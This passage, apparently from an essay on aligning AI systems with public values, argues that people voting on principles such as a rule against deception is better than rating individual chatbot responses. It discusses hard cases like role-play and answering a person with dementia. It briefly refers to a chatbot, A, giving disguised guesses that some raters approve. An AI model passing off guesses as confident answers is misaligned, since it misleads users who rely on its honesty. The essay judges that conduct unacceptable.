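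Much of this worry disappears if people vote on rules instead of individual responses. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recommends principles that come from a fair public process and that people actively endorse. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) evaluates written principles partly by Rawls's idea that a constitution should be acceptable to everyone it governs. That standard is harder to meet than majority support, and people might never agree on a long list of rules. But someone can support a rule against deception and still often vote for responses that break it without realising. A public process would give weight to their considered support for the rule, which a leaderboard doesn't record.

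People would still have to decide what counts as deception. A chatbot that plays a villain in a game the user requested will make false statements without deceiving anyone. It is harder to say how a chatbot should answer a person with dementia who keeps asking when her late husband will be home. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* allows principles to vary to some degree with the activity and with local customs, and the opinions of different groups would be useful evidence about how they should vary. In the example with two age groups, A's disguised guesses would be unacceptable even if most younger raters approved of them, but both groups could reasonably have a say in how often a chatbot should hedge.
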